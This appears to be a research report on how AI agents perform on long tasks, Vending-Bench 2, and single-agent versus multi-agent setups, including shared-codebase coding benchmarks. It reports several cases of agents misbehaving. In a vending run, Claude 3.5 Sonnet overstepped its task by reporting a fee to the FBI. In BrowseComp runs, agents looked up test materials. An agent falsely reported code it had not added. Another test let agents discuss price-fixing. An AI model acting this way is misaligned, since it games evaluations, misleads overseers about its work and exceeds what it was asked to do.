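Ord's original formula is therefore too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. With k = 0.6, the agent is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 4 hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute and a half. The 99% figure is very uncertain. METR's own S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long.

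Estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also fit a falling failure rate better than a constant one. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the typical lengths were three and six hours, a constant rate would predict 0.46², or 21%, for the longer tasks, and k = 0.6 would predict 31%. In March the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where a constant rate would predict 5% and k = 0.6 would predict 11%.

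A falling failure rate could reflect differences between tasks rather than agents becoming more careful as they work. Hamilton compared tasks of different lengths and did not follow agents through a single task. If an agent lacks a skill that a task requires, it will probably fail whether the task takes one hour or ten, so doubling the length reduces success less than a constant failure rate implies. GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others, which fits this explanation.

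Hamilton also found that k hardly changed from one generation of models to the next, while the overall failure rate dropped. So agents can now handle longer tasks because they fail less often at tasks of every length, not because they improved at long tasks in particular.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Small, regular improvements in an agent's failure rate can greatly increase what it can finish. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent with a horizon of 6.75 hours completes a 40-hour task less than 2% of the time, and most observers would say it can't do the task. One doubling of the horizon raises the success rate to 13%, a second to 36% and a third to 60%. At the current pace, three doublings take about 11 months.

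The agent improved steadily in that time, with its chance of failing in each hour of work halving three times at regular intervals. Someone who tested it only on 40-hour tasks would see almost no progress for years, then a new ability within a year. On one-hour tasks, its success rate would rise from 90% to 99%, which would look like routine improvement.

With k = 0.6 the change is more gradual, from 13% to 56% over the same three doublings. A strict pass mark makes it look abrupt again. If a company gives a job to an agent only when the agent succeeds at least half the time, it can go from never using agents for that job to using them routinely after a single new model.

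The horizon tends to rise with general ability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR has tested, the horizon at 80% reliability has doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises scores on many tests. At that rate, the three doublings in the example would take a gain of about fifteen points. This is only a correlation, but it shows how success on long tasks could seem to appear suddenly while general ability rises in a straight line.

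A jump in scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to plan in a new way. If success on shorter versions of the same task had already been rising for several model generations, a steadily falling failure rate alone may explain the jump.

### A year in the vending business

METR's tasks take people hours or days, while Vending-Bench 2, by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has one agent run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Each model goes through the simulated year five times, and its score is the average amount of money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

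The agent begins with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. The fees total $730 over the year, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt on day 260. To earn money, the agent searches the internet for products, negotiates with suppliers by email, moves stock from storage into the machine and sets prices. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, adds that sales depend on the day, season, weather and price. Payments are irreversible, the agent pays for the tokens it produces, and no user is available to answer questions.

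Each of these decisions is easy, but keeping thousands of them consistent is hard. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, but the agent's context window holds only about 69,000 tokens, so the harness removes older material as the run continues. The agent has tools for writing notes and setting reminders. If it orders drinks in March for delivery in April, it will probably have lost the original message by then and will need a note of what it bought, from whom, and when the delivery is due.

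Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published the original version of the test in 2025. In the runs that went wrong, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its goods had arrived because the delivery date had come. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which suggests that a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

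The second version adds suppliers who ask for unreasonable prices or change the terms of a deal, along with late deliveries, supplier failures and customers who want refunds. An agent can follow its plan perfectly and still lose money because it trusted the wrong company. Andon Labs reported that GPT-5.1 was too trusting and in one case paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

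Good runs depend heavily on the choice of supplier. Finding a good supplier early is worth more than finding one late, because every later order is cheaper and the savings can pay for more stock. Andon Labs attributed Gemini 3 Pro's high score partly to its skill at finding suppliers with good prices, while other models relied more on negotiation. Gemini 3 Pro also kept using its tools at a steady rate throughout the year.

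Pricing and cash reserves matter for similar reasons. Demand changes with the season and the weather, so an agent has to compare sales at different prices over weeks, and it needs good enough notes to do that. Reserves protect it from bad luck. Suppose an agent with $400 and an empty machine spends $390 on one order. The remaining $10 covers five days of fees, so a delivery delay of 15 days would bankrupt it. If it ordered half as much, it could survive the same delay and also pay a second supplier.

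Scores have risen with newer models. *Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro led in late November 2025 with an average of $5,478, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with $4,967 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $3,839. Anthropic reported about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 later that year, but this score isn't comparable with the others because it came from a different version of the test, in which three agents competed and also discussed fixing prices.

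These balances are well above the starting $500, but Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. By that standard, even $8,000 is a poor result, and an agent can stay coherent for a year without planning especially well. Profits from early decisions also pay for later ones, so a model that earns twice as much may be only slightly better at choosing suppliers or setting prices. With only five runs per model, one very good or very bad year can noticeably change the average.

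### Work for companies and freelance clients

Agents do worse on real work than their time horizons suggest. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 80% success at 4 hours in early 2026. Naam concludes that charts based on METR's tasks badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

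Part of this gap comes from how people measure time. A professional who knows a project may finish a task in a fraction of the time METR's contractors would need, so a 16-minute task at OpenAI could count as a much longer one on METR's scale. Naam accepts this but notes that this difference is usually estimated at no more than tenfold, while he calculates gaps of more than thirtyfold between OpenAI's and Google's figures and the horizons that newer models' general ability would predict. The rest may reflect vague goals and dependence on other people's work, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

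Agents' success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Professionals had already done the projects for pay, and half had taken more than about 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents often delivered poor-quality work, left out parts of the job or produced files that wouldn't open, so many failures had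 little to do with long-range planning.

Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. If all the projects were equally long, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would require a horizon only about four times as long under Ord's original formula, or about 11 times as long with k = 0.6. The second figure is close to the twelvefold growth that a doubling every 3.6 months would produce over the same period.

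## A lead agent with helpers, compared with one agent alone

A lead agent with helpers can draw on more material than it could read alone. Companies now build this arrangement into products, and several studies have compared it with a single agent.

### One query through Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the team of agents behind Claude's Research feature. In the version Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the helpers on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. One test task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system handles a task like this in five steps.

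1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window. It needs this copy because the harness cuts the record short once it passes 200,000 tokens.
2. The lead agent divides the question and writes a brief for each helper. The brief gives the objective, the format of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of that helper's part. Here, one brief might name ten companies, ask for a table of their directors and recommend official filings.
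3. Three to five helpers search at the same time, and each can run several searches at once. After every result, a helper judges its quality, looks for gaps and chooses the next query.
4. The helpers send back condensed findings. The lead agent merges them and decides whether to send out more helpers.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and finds the source of each claim.

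A single Opus 4 agent failed this question because it searched slowly, one step after another. According to Anthropic, running helpers and searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

The lead agent has to wait for the slowest helper in a batch to finish. In the meantime, the lead can't correct a helper that has misread its brief, and the helpers can't tell each other what they have found. Details can also get lost when the lead rewrites a helper's findings. Anthropic therefore suggests that helpers save long results, such as code or tables, to files and send the lead only a reference.

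Early versions divided the work badly. Some lead agents created 50 helpers for a simple question, and some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When a lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the instructions. Agents were poor at judging how much effort a question needed, so the lead agent's instructions now include rules for this. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten helpers. So at least in 2025, a good part of the agents' skill at dividing work came from instructions written by people.

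### What the extra tokens bought

On Anthropic's internal research test, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. The team also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

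Anthropic thinks that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. It analysed scores on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Teams let a system keep using tokens after a single agent would have filled its context window.

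Single agents have since become much better at BrowseComp. On Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, a relative gain of only 5%, although the team had about a quarter fewer wrong answers. The older Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% alone and 86.6% as a team. These gains are far smaller than the 90.2% gain from 2025, but that figure came from a different test, and a model that already scores 84% can't improve by 90%.

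The agents may have earned some of the score by looking up the test instead of researching the answers. PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, which summarises an Anthropic article, explains that in some runs the agents searched at length, began to suspect that the question came from an AI test, and looked for the test's materials. When Anthropic reran the suspicious problems with those search results blocked, the team's score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

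Upgrading the model raised the score more than adding helpers did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Steel.dev lists Opus 5 at 90.8% as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, which is 6.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 scored alone. Helpers had added 4.2 points to Opus 4.8's score, though the token budgets may have differed.

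Companies now sell teams of agents under a single model's name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a multi-agent version called Sol Ultra. LLM Reference, a site that collects test scores, gives standard Sol 90.4% on BrowseComp and lists Sol Ultra's result separately. Otherwise, a reader could mistake the effect of the helpers for an improvement in the model.

### Five team structures on six benchmarks

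Kim and colleagues tested whether such gains extend to other kinds of work. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one team structure and one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All configurations had the same tools and task instructions.

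The researchers compared a single agent with four other setups: a lead agent with three helpers, a team of three peers that debated for three rounds, a hybrid of those two, and three independent copies. A program joined the copies' outputs without voting or picking the best answer, so the copies were a much weaker baseline than best-of-N.

The table shows average success rates for a single agent and three of the other arrangements.

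| Benchmark | One agent | Lead agent with helpers | Peer team | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: questions for a junior analyst | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: facts spread across websites | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench: email, calendar and other office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
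| Terminal-Bench: jobs on the command line | 34% | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| PlanCraft: making items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of 80.8% and loss of 70.0% are relative changes. The lead agent's score on finance questions rose from 35% to 63%, and the independent copies' score on PlanCraft fell from 57% to 17%. Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Single agents averaged 46.6%, lead agents with helpers 46.3%, peer teams 47.7% and hybrid teams 45.2%.

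The difference between finance and PlanCraft comes from how easily the work can be divided. To answer a question about a merger, one helper can look at news and regulation, another at the companies' filings, and a third at the effect on operations. None needs the others' results before starting. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and covered less.

PlanCraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the item, which took three turns. A lead agent assigned the recipe lookup to one helper, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so delegating those two jobs was pointless and the team spent its effort on unnecessary messages.

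Kim and colleagues intended to give teams and single agents equal budgets, but the teams may have had more. They say the total number of passes through the loop was matched, but in their appendix a single agent gets 10 passes, while three helpers with three passes each in up to five rounds could make 45. Lead-agent teams also had almost the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on finance questions could therefore come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing because the teams did worse despite any extra computation.

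### How errors spread

A helper's mistake can end up in the final answer if nobody checks it. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent copies, 7.8 in peer teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in teams with a lead agent. Their explanation is that a lead agent compares its helpers' findings before merging them, and peers challenge each other, but independent copies pass on every mistake unchecked.

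These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of the extra work that failures caused, so they don't mean that independent copies gave 17 times as many wrong answers. A more direct measure is the ratio of failure rates. Independent copies failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The token-based factors also had no significant effect on success in the researchers' statistical model once it included other features of the team.

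The kinds of error are more informative. Single agents left out a relevant fact or earlier finding in roughly 16–25% of cases. The rate was 8.3% with a lead agent and 24.1% with independent copies, which fits the idea that a lead agent notices gaps when it puts the parts together. Teams also made mistakes of their own, such as misreading messages or having two agents take the same job. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with a lead agent, 3.2% in peer teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules about who talks to whom.

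### Why gains shrink once one agent does well

Kim and colleagues found that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The simplest explanation is that there are fewer failures left to correct, while coordination takes the same effort. More discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and this risk grows when more of the answers are right to begin with.

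*PACE*, an audit of team studies by Seyed Mahmoud Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) and unrelated to the paper of that name on cheap tests, expresses this in a formula. Suppose that agents give the right answer with probability p. In each round of discussion, a wrong answer becomes right with probability a, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability b. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × a − p × b.

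If a round of discussion corrects a fraction a of the wrong answers and makes a fraction b of the right answers wrong, it raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy, p, is below a/(a + b). With a = 30% and b = 20%, the threshold is 60%. A round of discussion would then raise an accuracy of 35% by 12.5 points, but lower an accuracy of 80% by 10 points.

The formula treats a and b as fixed, although they depend on what the other agents say. But it shows why the threshold should vary between tasks. If a reliable outside check, such as a software test, rejected most harmful changes and reduced b to 2%, the threshold would rise to about 94%, and discussion would help even an agent that was right 80% of the time.

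The benchmark averages don't always follow the 45% rule. Single agents scored below 45% on Terminal-Bench, but adding a lead agent still made results worse. On WorkBench, peer teams did slightly better than single agents, even though the single agents scored above 45%.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. In the researchers' model, the term for shrinking gains had a p-value of 0.004 when they treated all 260 configurations as independent. But the configurations came from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. Allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard. The paper still calls the effect robust. It cites a p-value of 0.004 after this correction, but that value belongs to a different term, which shows only that success rates are higher where a single agent already does well.

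Chance can also produce this pattern in small samples. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-nano rose from 5% alone to 35% with a lead agent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. Each configuration was tested on 20 tasks, so these were changes from one success to seven and from 14 to 11. If luck made an agent's score alone unusually low or high, a second attempt would probably land closer to its average, with or without helpers.

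### What an R² of 0.373 can predict

Kim and colleagues combined their results in an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the amount of overlap between agents' work. They judged the equation by its R², defined as

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

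where yᵢ is the actual success rate, ŷᵢ the predicted one and ȳ the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. "Cross-validated" means that the researchers fitted the equation to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration.

An R² of 0.373 means the equation's squared errors are 37.3% smaller than those from guessing the average. The typical error shrinks by only about 21%, because √(1 − 0.373) is about 0.79. If success rates usually lay about 20 points from the average, the equation's predictions would usually be off by about 16. That is accurate enough to predict that a strong model will probably do better than a weak one on a familiar kind of task, but not to forecast a particular team's score.

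The equation also predicts success rates, not the benefit of using a team. Much of the variation in success comes from the model and the task, whatever the team structure. A simpler version using only general ability, tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding all the measures of coordination and their interactions raised this by only 0.013.

The researchers cross-validated the equation on configurations from the same six benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it predicts performance on new kinds of work. When they left out a whole benchmark and used the equation to predict its scores, the predictions were poor.

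Choosing the best structure for a known benchmark seems easier. The researchers report that the equation chose correctly for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it failed on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It selected the hybrid team for all three, with a predicted score of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a lead-agent or peer team did better with each model.

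These three models also have the same score on the index of general ability, but their best teams improved on a single agent by very different amounts.

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The teams performed at similar levels, and the models that had done worst alone gained the most. General ability therefore didn't determine how much a team helped.

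The study can't show whether stronger models coordinate more efficiently, because the researchers gave each team structure a single value for each measure of coordination, such as overhead and overlap, regardless of the model. A team of GPT-5 agents therefore counted as no more efficient than a team of GPT-5-nano agents with the same structure.

### Teams and single agents at equal cost

In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) asked whether dividing a job into roles helps when the number of model calls is fixed. They used one small model with 7 billion parameters and did not train it. In their team, a planner set a subgoal every few steps, an executor chose each action, and a critic offered a one-line correction when progress stalled. An automatic search then improved the instructions for each role. They compared this team with an executor working alone, and the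 search for its instructions had the same total budget of model calls.

On 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the single agent with improved instructions succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points, or two tasks. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed. If the two were equally likely to win each of these 16 tasks, a split at least as uneven as nine to seven would occur 80% of the time (p = 0.80).

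The team and the single agent had equal budgets only during the search for better instructions. On the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0, but gained almost nothing. Better instructions for the executor, by contrast, had raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points. The search left the planner's and critic's instructions empty, and according to the paper, neither role changed the executor's decisions. On WebShop, a simulation of online shopping, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could be due to chance.

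With this many tasks, the results are roughly compatible with anything from a 4-point disadvantage to a 7-point advantage for the team, so a p-value of 0.80 doesn't prove that the two are equal. The experiment is also weak evidence about Anthropic's kind of system, because the experiment's three roles shared one sequence of actions, much like the helpers in PlanCraft, and had no separate parts to work on at the same time. A 7-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to plan or criticise usefully.

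*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams that had the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required a chain of facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Single agents matched or beat the teams.

Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material from which an agent wrote it. A team can lose information with each summary, so it has no advantage over a single agent that uses all the material perfectly. Real agents don't use long contexts perfectly, so teams should become competitive when a single agent overlooks much of what it has read. Teams can also catch up by using more computation.

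*PACE* re-examined nine studies, including those of Kim and of Tran and Kiela. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single agent that got one attempt. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent got several independent attempts, combined for example by a majority vote. Across all comparisons where the single agent got several attempts or the two sides were matched on a resource, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than the single agent. This average isn't an estimate for teams in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits and many of the tests were ordinary exam-style questions with no work to divide among agents.

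### The MAST list of team failures

In 2025, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways teams of agents fail. The researchers developed it from 150 records of team runs and later released more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

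The list has three groups of failures. System design failures include ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Failures between agents include not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information and ignoring what another agent said. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving wrong work.

Few of these failures came from poor communication. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), withheld information made up 0.8% of cases and ignored messages 1.9%, while ignoring the task's instructions made up 11.8% and approving wrong work 9.1%. A single agent can also make those last two mistakes, so a model that follows instructions and checks its work more carefully should improve a team even if it has no special skill at teamwork.

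Better models have not eliminated the checking problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to investigations by three newer models and compared how often failed and successful runs contained an incorrect check.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect checks distinguished failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other failure on the list. This doesn't prove that they caused runs to fail, since an agent that submits a wrong answer has often approved it first. But the large differences between models suggest that incorrect checks can become less common as models improve.

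Changes to the harness remove other failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST defines lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps for agents that all share one process. These failures don't arise in that form when each agent has its own context. But separate contexts bring different problems. A lead agent may leave its helpers without guidance, distort a task's scope when delegating it, or delegate work and then not use the result.

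A more able model can write clearer briefs and notice more gaps, but a helper can ask the lead agent questions only if the system lets it. In Anthropic's 2025 system, a helper with an unclear brief couldn't question the lead agent during its search. MAST would classify this as a failure to ask for clarification, but fixing it would require a different harness.

### When dividing the work pays

A lead agent with helpers is most likely to be worth its cost when the parts of a task don't depend on each other and there is too much material for one agent to read well. The board-member question meets both conditions, because each company's directors can be looked up separately and the search results would quickly fill one context window. In 2025, Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poorer fit because their parts depend more on each other. Teams of agents that share a codebase also need additional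 ways to avoid conflicting changes.

*PACE* argues that when material is split among agents but one agent could easily read it all, messages between them can't add any information, though they may still help a model that reasons imperfectly. Agents do have to communicate if none of them starts with all the information needed to reach the answer. *PACE* says communication can also help when an outside program can check proposed changes, or when the agents run on different models that make different mistakes.

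Whether helpers are worth their cost also depends on the value of a correct answer. Suppose a single agent costs $2 per question and a team costs $7.50, nearly four times as much, in line with Anthropic's token figures. If helpers raise the success rate from 35% to 63%, as they did on finance questions, the team gets 28 more correct answers per 100 questions for an extra $550, or about $20 each. That might be worthwhile for an investment firm but not for someone with a casual question. On BrowseComp, where helpers raised Opus 4.8 from 84.3% to 88.5%, each additional correct answer would cost about $131 at the same prices.

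A company can save money by using a cheaper model for some of the agents. Anthropic put its stronger model in charge, but Kim and colleagues found a small advantage for the reverse. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak lead with strong helpers beat a strong lead with weak helpers by 2 to 5 points in all three model families, though with 100 questions per test, none of these differences is reliable alone. Helpers do the searching and reading, so a weak helper may miss a fact that even an excellent lead agent can't recover. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

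## Coding agents that share a codebase

Programmers who share a codebase usually work on separate copies and merge their changes with a version-control program, most often Git. Git combines edits to different lines automatically. When two people have changed the same lines, it reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined code should be. A merge without conflicts can still break the software, for example if one programmer's function now returns a list and the other's code was written to handle a dictionary. Agents that share a codebase run into both problems.

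### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests how well pairs of agents coordinate when they change the same code. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task calls for two new features in the same starting code, and each agent receives only one of them. The features are small, with about 52 changed lines on average. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, which shows that the features are compatible. But their solutions to the individual features conflict in 77% of tasks, so two agents that ignore each other will often make conflicting changes.

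A task runs in four steps.

1. Each agent gets a description of its own feature and a separate copy of the code. It can't see the other agent's feature or files.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. Either can send a message in ordinary language at any moment, and the harness adds it to the other's next prompt.
3. Git merges the two sets of changes. If the result fails, a program tries keeping both sides' lines, and then a small language model tidies up trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting.
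4. The merged code has to pass the tests for both features. The agents may divide the work differently if they like, since only the merged result counts.

For comparison, a single agent received both features. The table gives success rates calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
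| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The paper rounds the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs to 25% and describes it as about half that of one agent. By its own counts, the pairs succeeded 42% and 45% less often than one agent. Better coding models didn't always have smaller drops. MiniMax-M2 was much better at coding than either Qwen model, but its success rate fell by the largest proportion.

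In a small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Larger teams presumably had more features to fit together, so coordination may not explain the whole drop.

Dividing the work doesn't have to lower success rates this much. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Weak coding doesn't fully explain the agents' failures, because the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

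### What the agents told each other

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but pairs did no better with messages than without. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way. Messages did help pairs avoid conflicts. With a plain Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without, but the later clean-up steps removed this advantage.

Khatua and colleagues report that agents were fairly good at agreeing on where each would edit but poor at agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines of a file without any overlap but failed because the agents never discussed the parameter values that both halves had to use. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they required agents to name exact line ranges and prevent every merge conflict but gave much less guidance on agreeing on a design.

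The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% failed mainly because communication broke down, for example when an agent never answered a direct question.

One of the broken promises shows why separate copies make teamwork difficult. An agent told its partner that it would add a check at lines 100–104, where it would run first in a function, and later reported that it had done so. The partner relied on this report, but the check was missing after the merge. An agent working alone could have found the gap by opening the file, but the partner had no access to it and had to trust the message. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the code they have written into their messages,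 so that their partners have something to verify.

### Making someone responsible for the merge

Pairs of newer models can come much closer to matching a single agent's performance. CooperBench (2026) reported on its website in May that one GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the tasks and two working as peers solved 51%, a loss of 5 points compared with 20 for GPT-5. This time the peers could also exchange code through Git, which may explain part of the improvement.

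In 32% of tasks, the two peers handed in identical code. According to the report, the agents kept pulling in each other's changes until both had the same single feature. That can't be true of every such task, because 51% of tasks passed but only 13% ended in a clean merge of different code. Many agents must have handed in code that already contained both features.

A lead agent with one helper scored 62%, higher than either of the other arrangements. Each agent built one feature, then the lead merged the helper's code with its own and reran the tests. Merging and testing took about two minutes, which made the team slightly slower than a single agent. Shared notes and a shared task list also helped. On a sample of 50 tasks, the team passed 31 with both, 15 of 46 without the notes, and 20 of 48 without the list. The report doesn't give token counts, so extra computation could explain part of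 the team's advantage over a single agent.

Some failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Relic* that 183 of the 652 tasks had tests that went beyond the instructions or contradicted them. In one case, the description names a parameter "compress", but the tests use "compression". With those 183 tasks excluded, GPT-5.5 scored 74% with a lead agent, 66% alone and 59% as two peers, the same order as on the full set.

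Du and colleagues also tested their own system, in which two peers review each other's work and must both approve the same merged version before they submit it. The agents can also propose rules for the harness to enforce. The fairest comparison covers 47 tasks and uses Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. One agent solved 26 tasks, two ordinary peers solved 13, and two peers in the new system solved 28. The new system's lead over ordinary peers probably isn't chance, but its lead over one agent could easily be. Ordinary pairs of Opus 4.6 solved only half as many tasks as one agent, even though the model is newer than GPT-5.

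Du and colleagues' headline score of 79% is weaker evidence because they compared their system on Opus 4.6 with other systems on GPT-5.5, and looked for faulty tasks while their system was running. Before they removed any tasks, their system scored 63.0% and the lead-agent team scored 63.5%.

### Agents that work for different developers

A lead agent can merge everyone's work only if it knows about all of it. In a large company, two developers might give requests to two agents that don't know about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 155 tasks of this kind. In some, both requests change the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants the option of descending order. Both requests can be met, but only by writing a new version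 that does both. In the other tasks, the agents edit different code that has to work together.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on the 85 tasks it attempted.

| Arrangement | Requests that change the same code | Code that has to fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
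| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

Six combinations of open models and harnesses showed the same pattern. On requests that change the same code, they averaged 60% with one agent and 19% with two agents unaware of each other. So the problem persists in newer models, although pairs of GPT-5.5 agents nearly matched a single agent on CooperBench.

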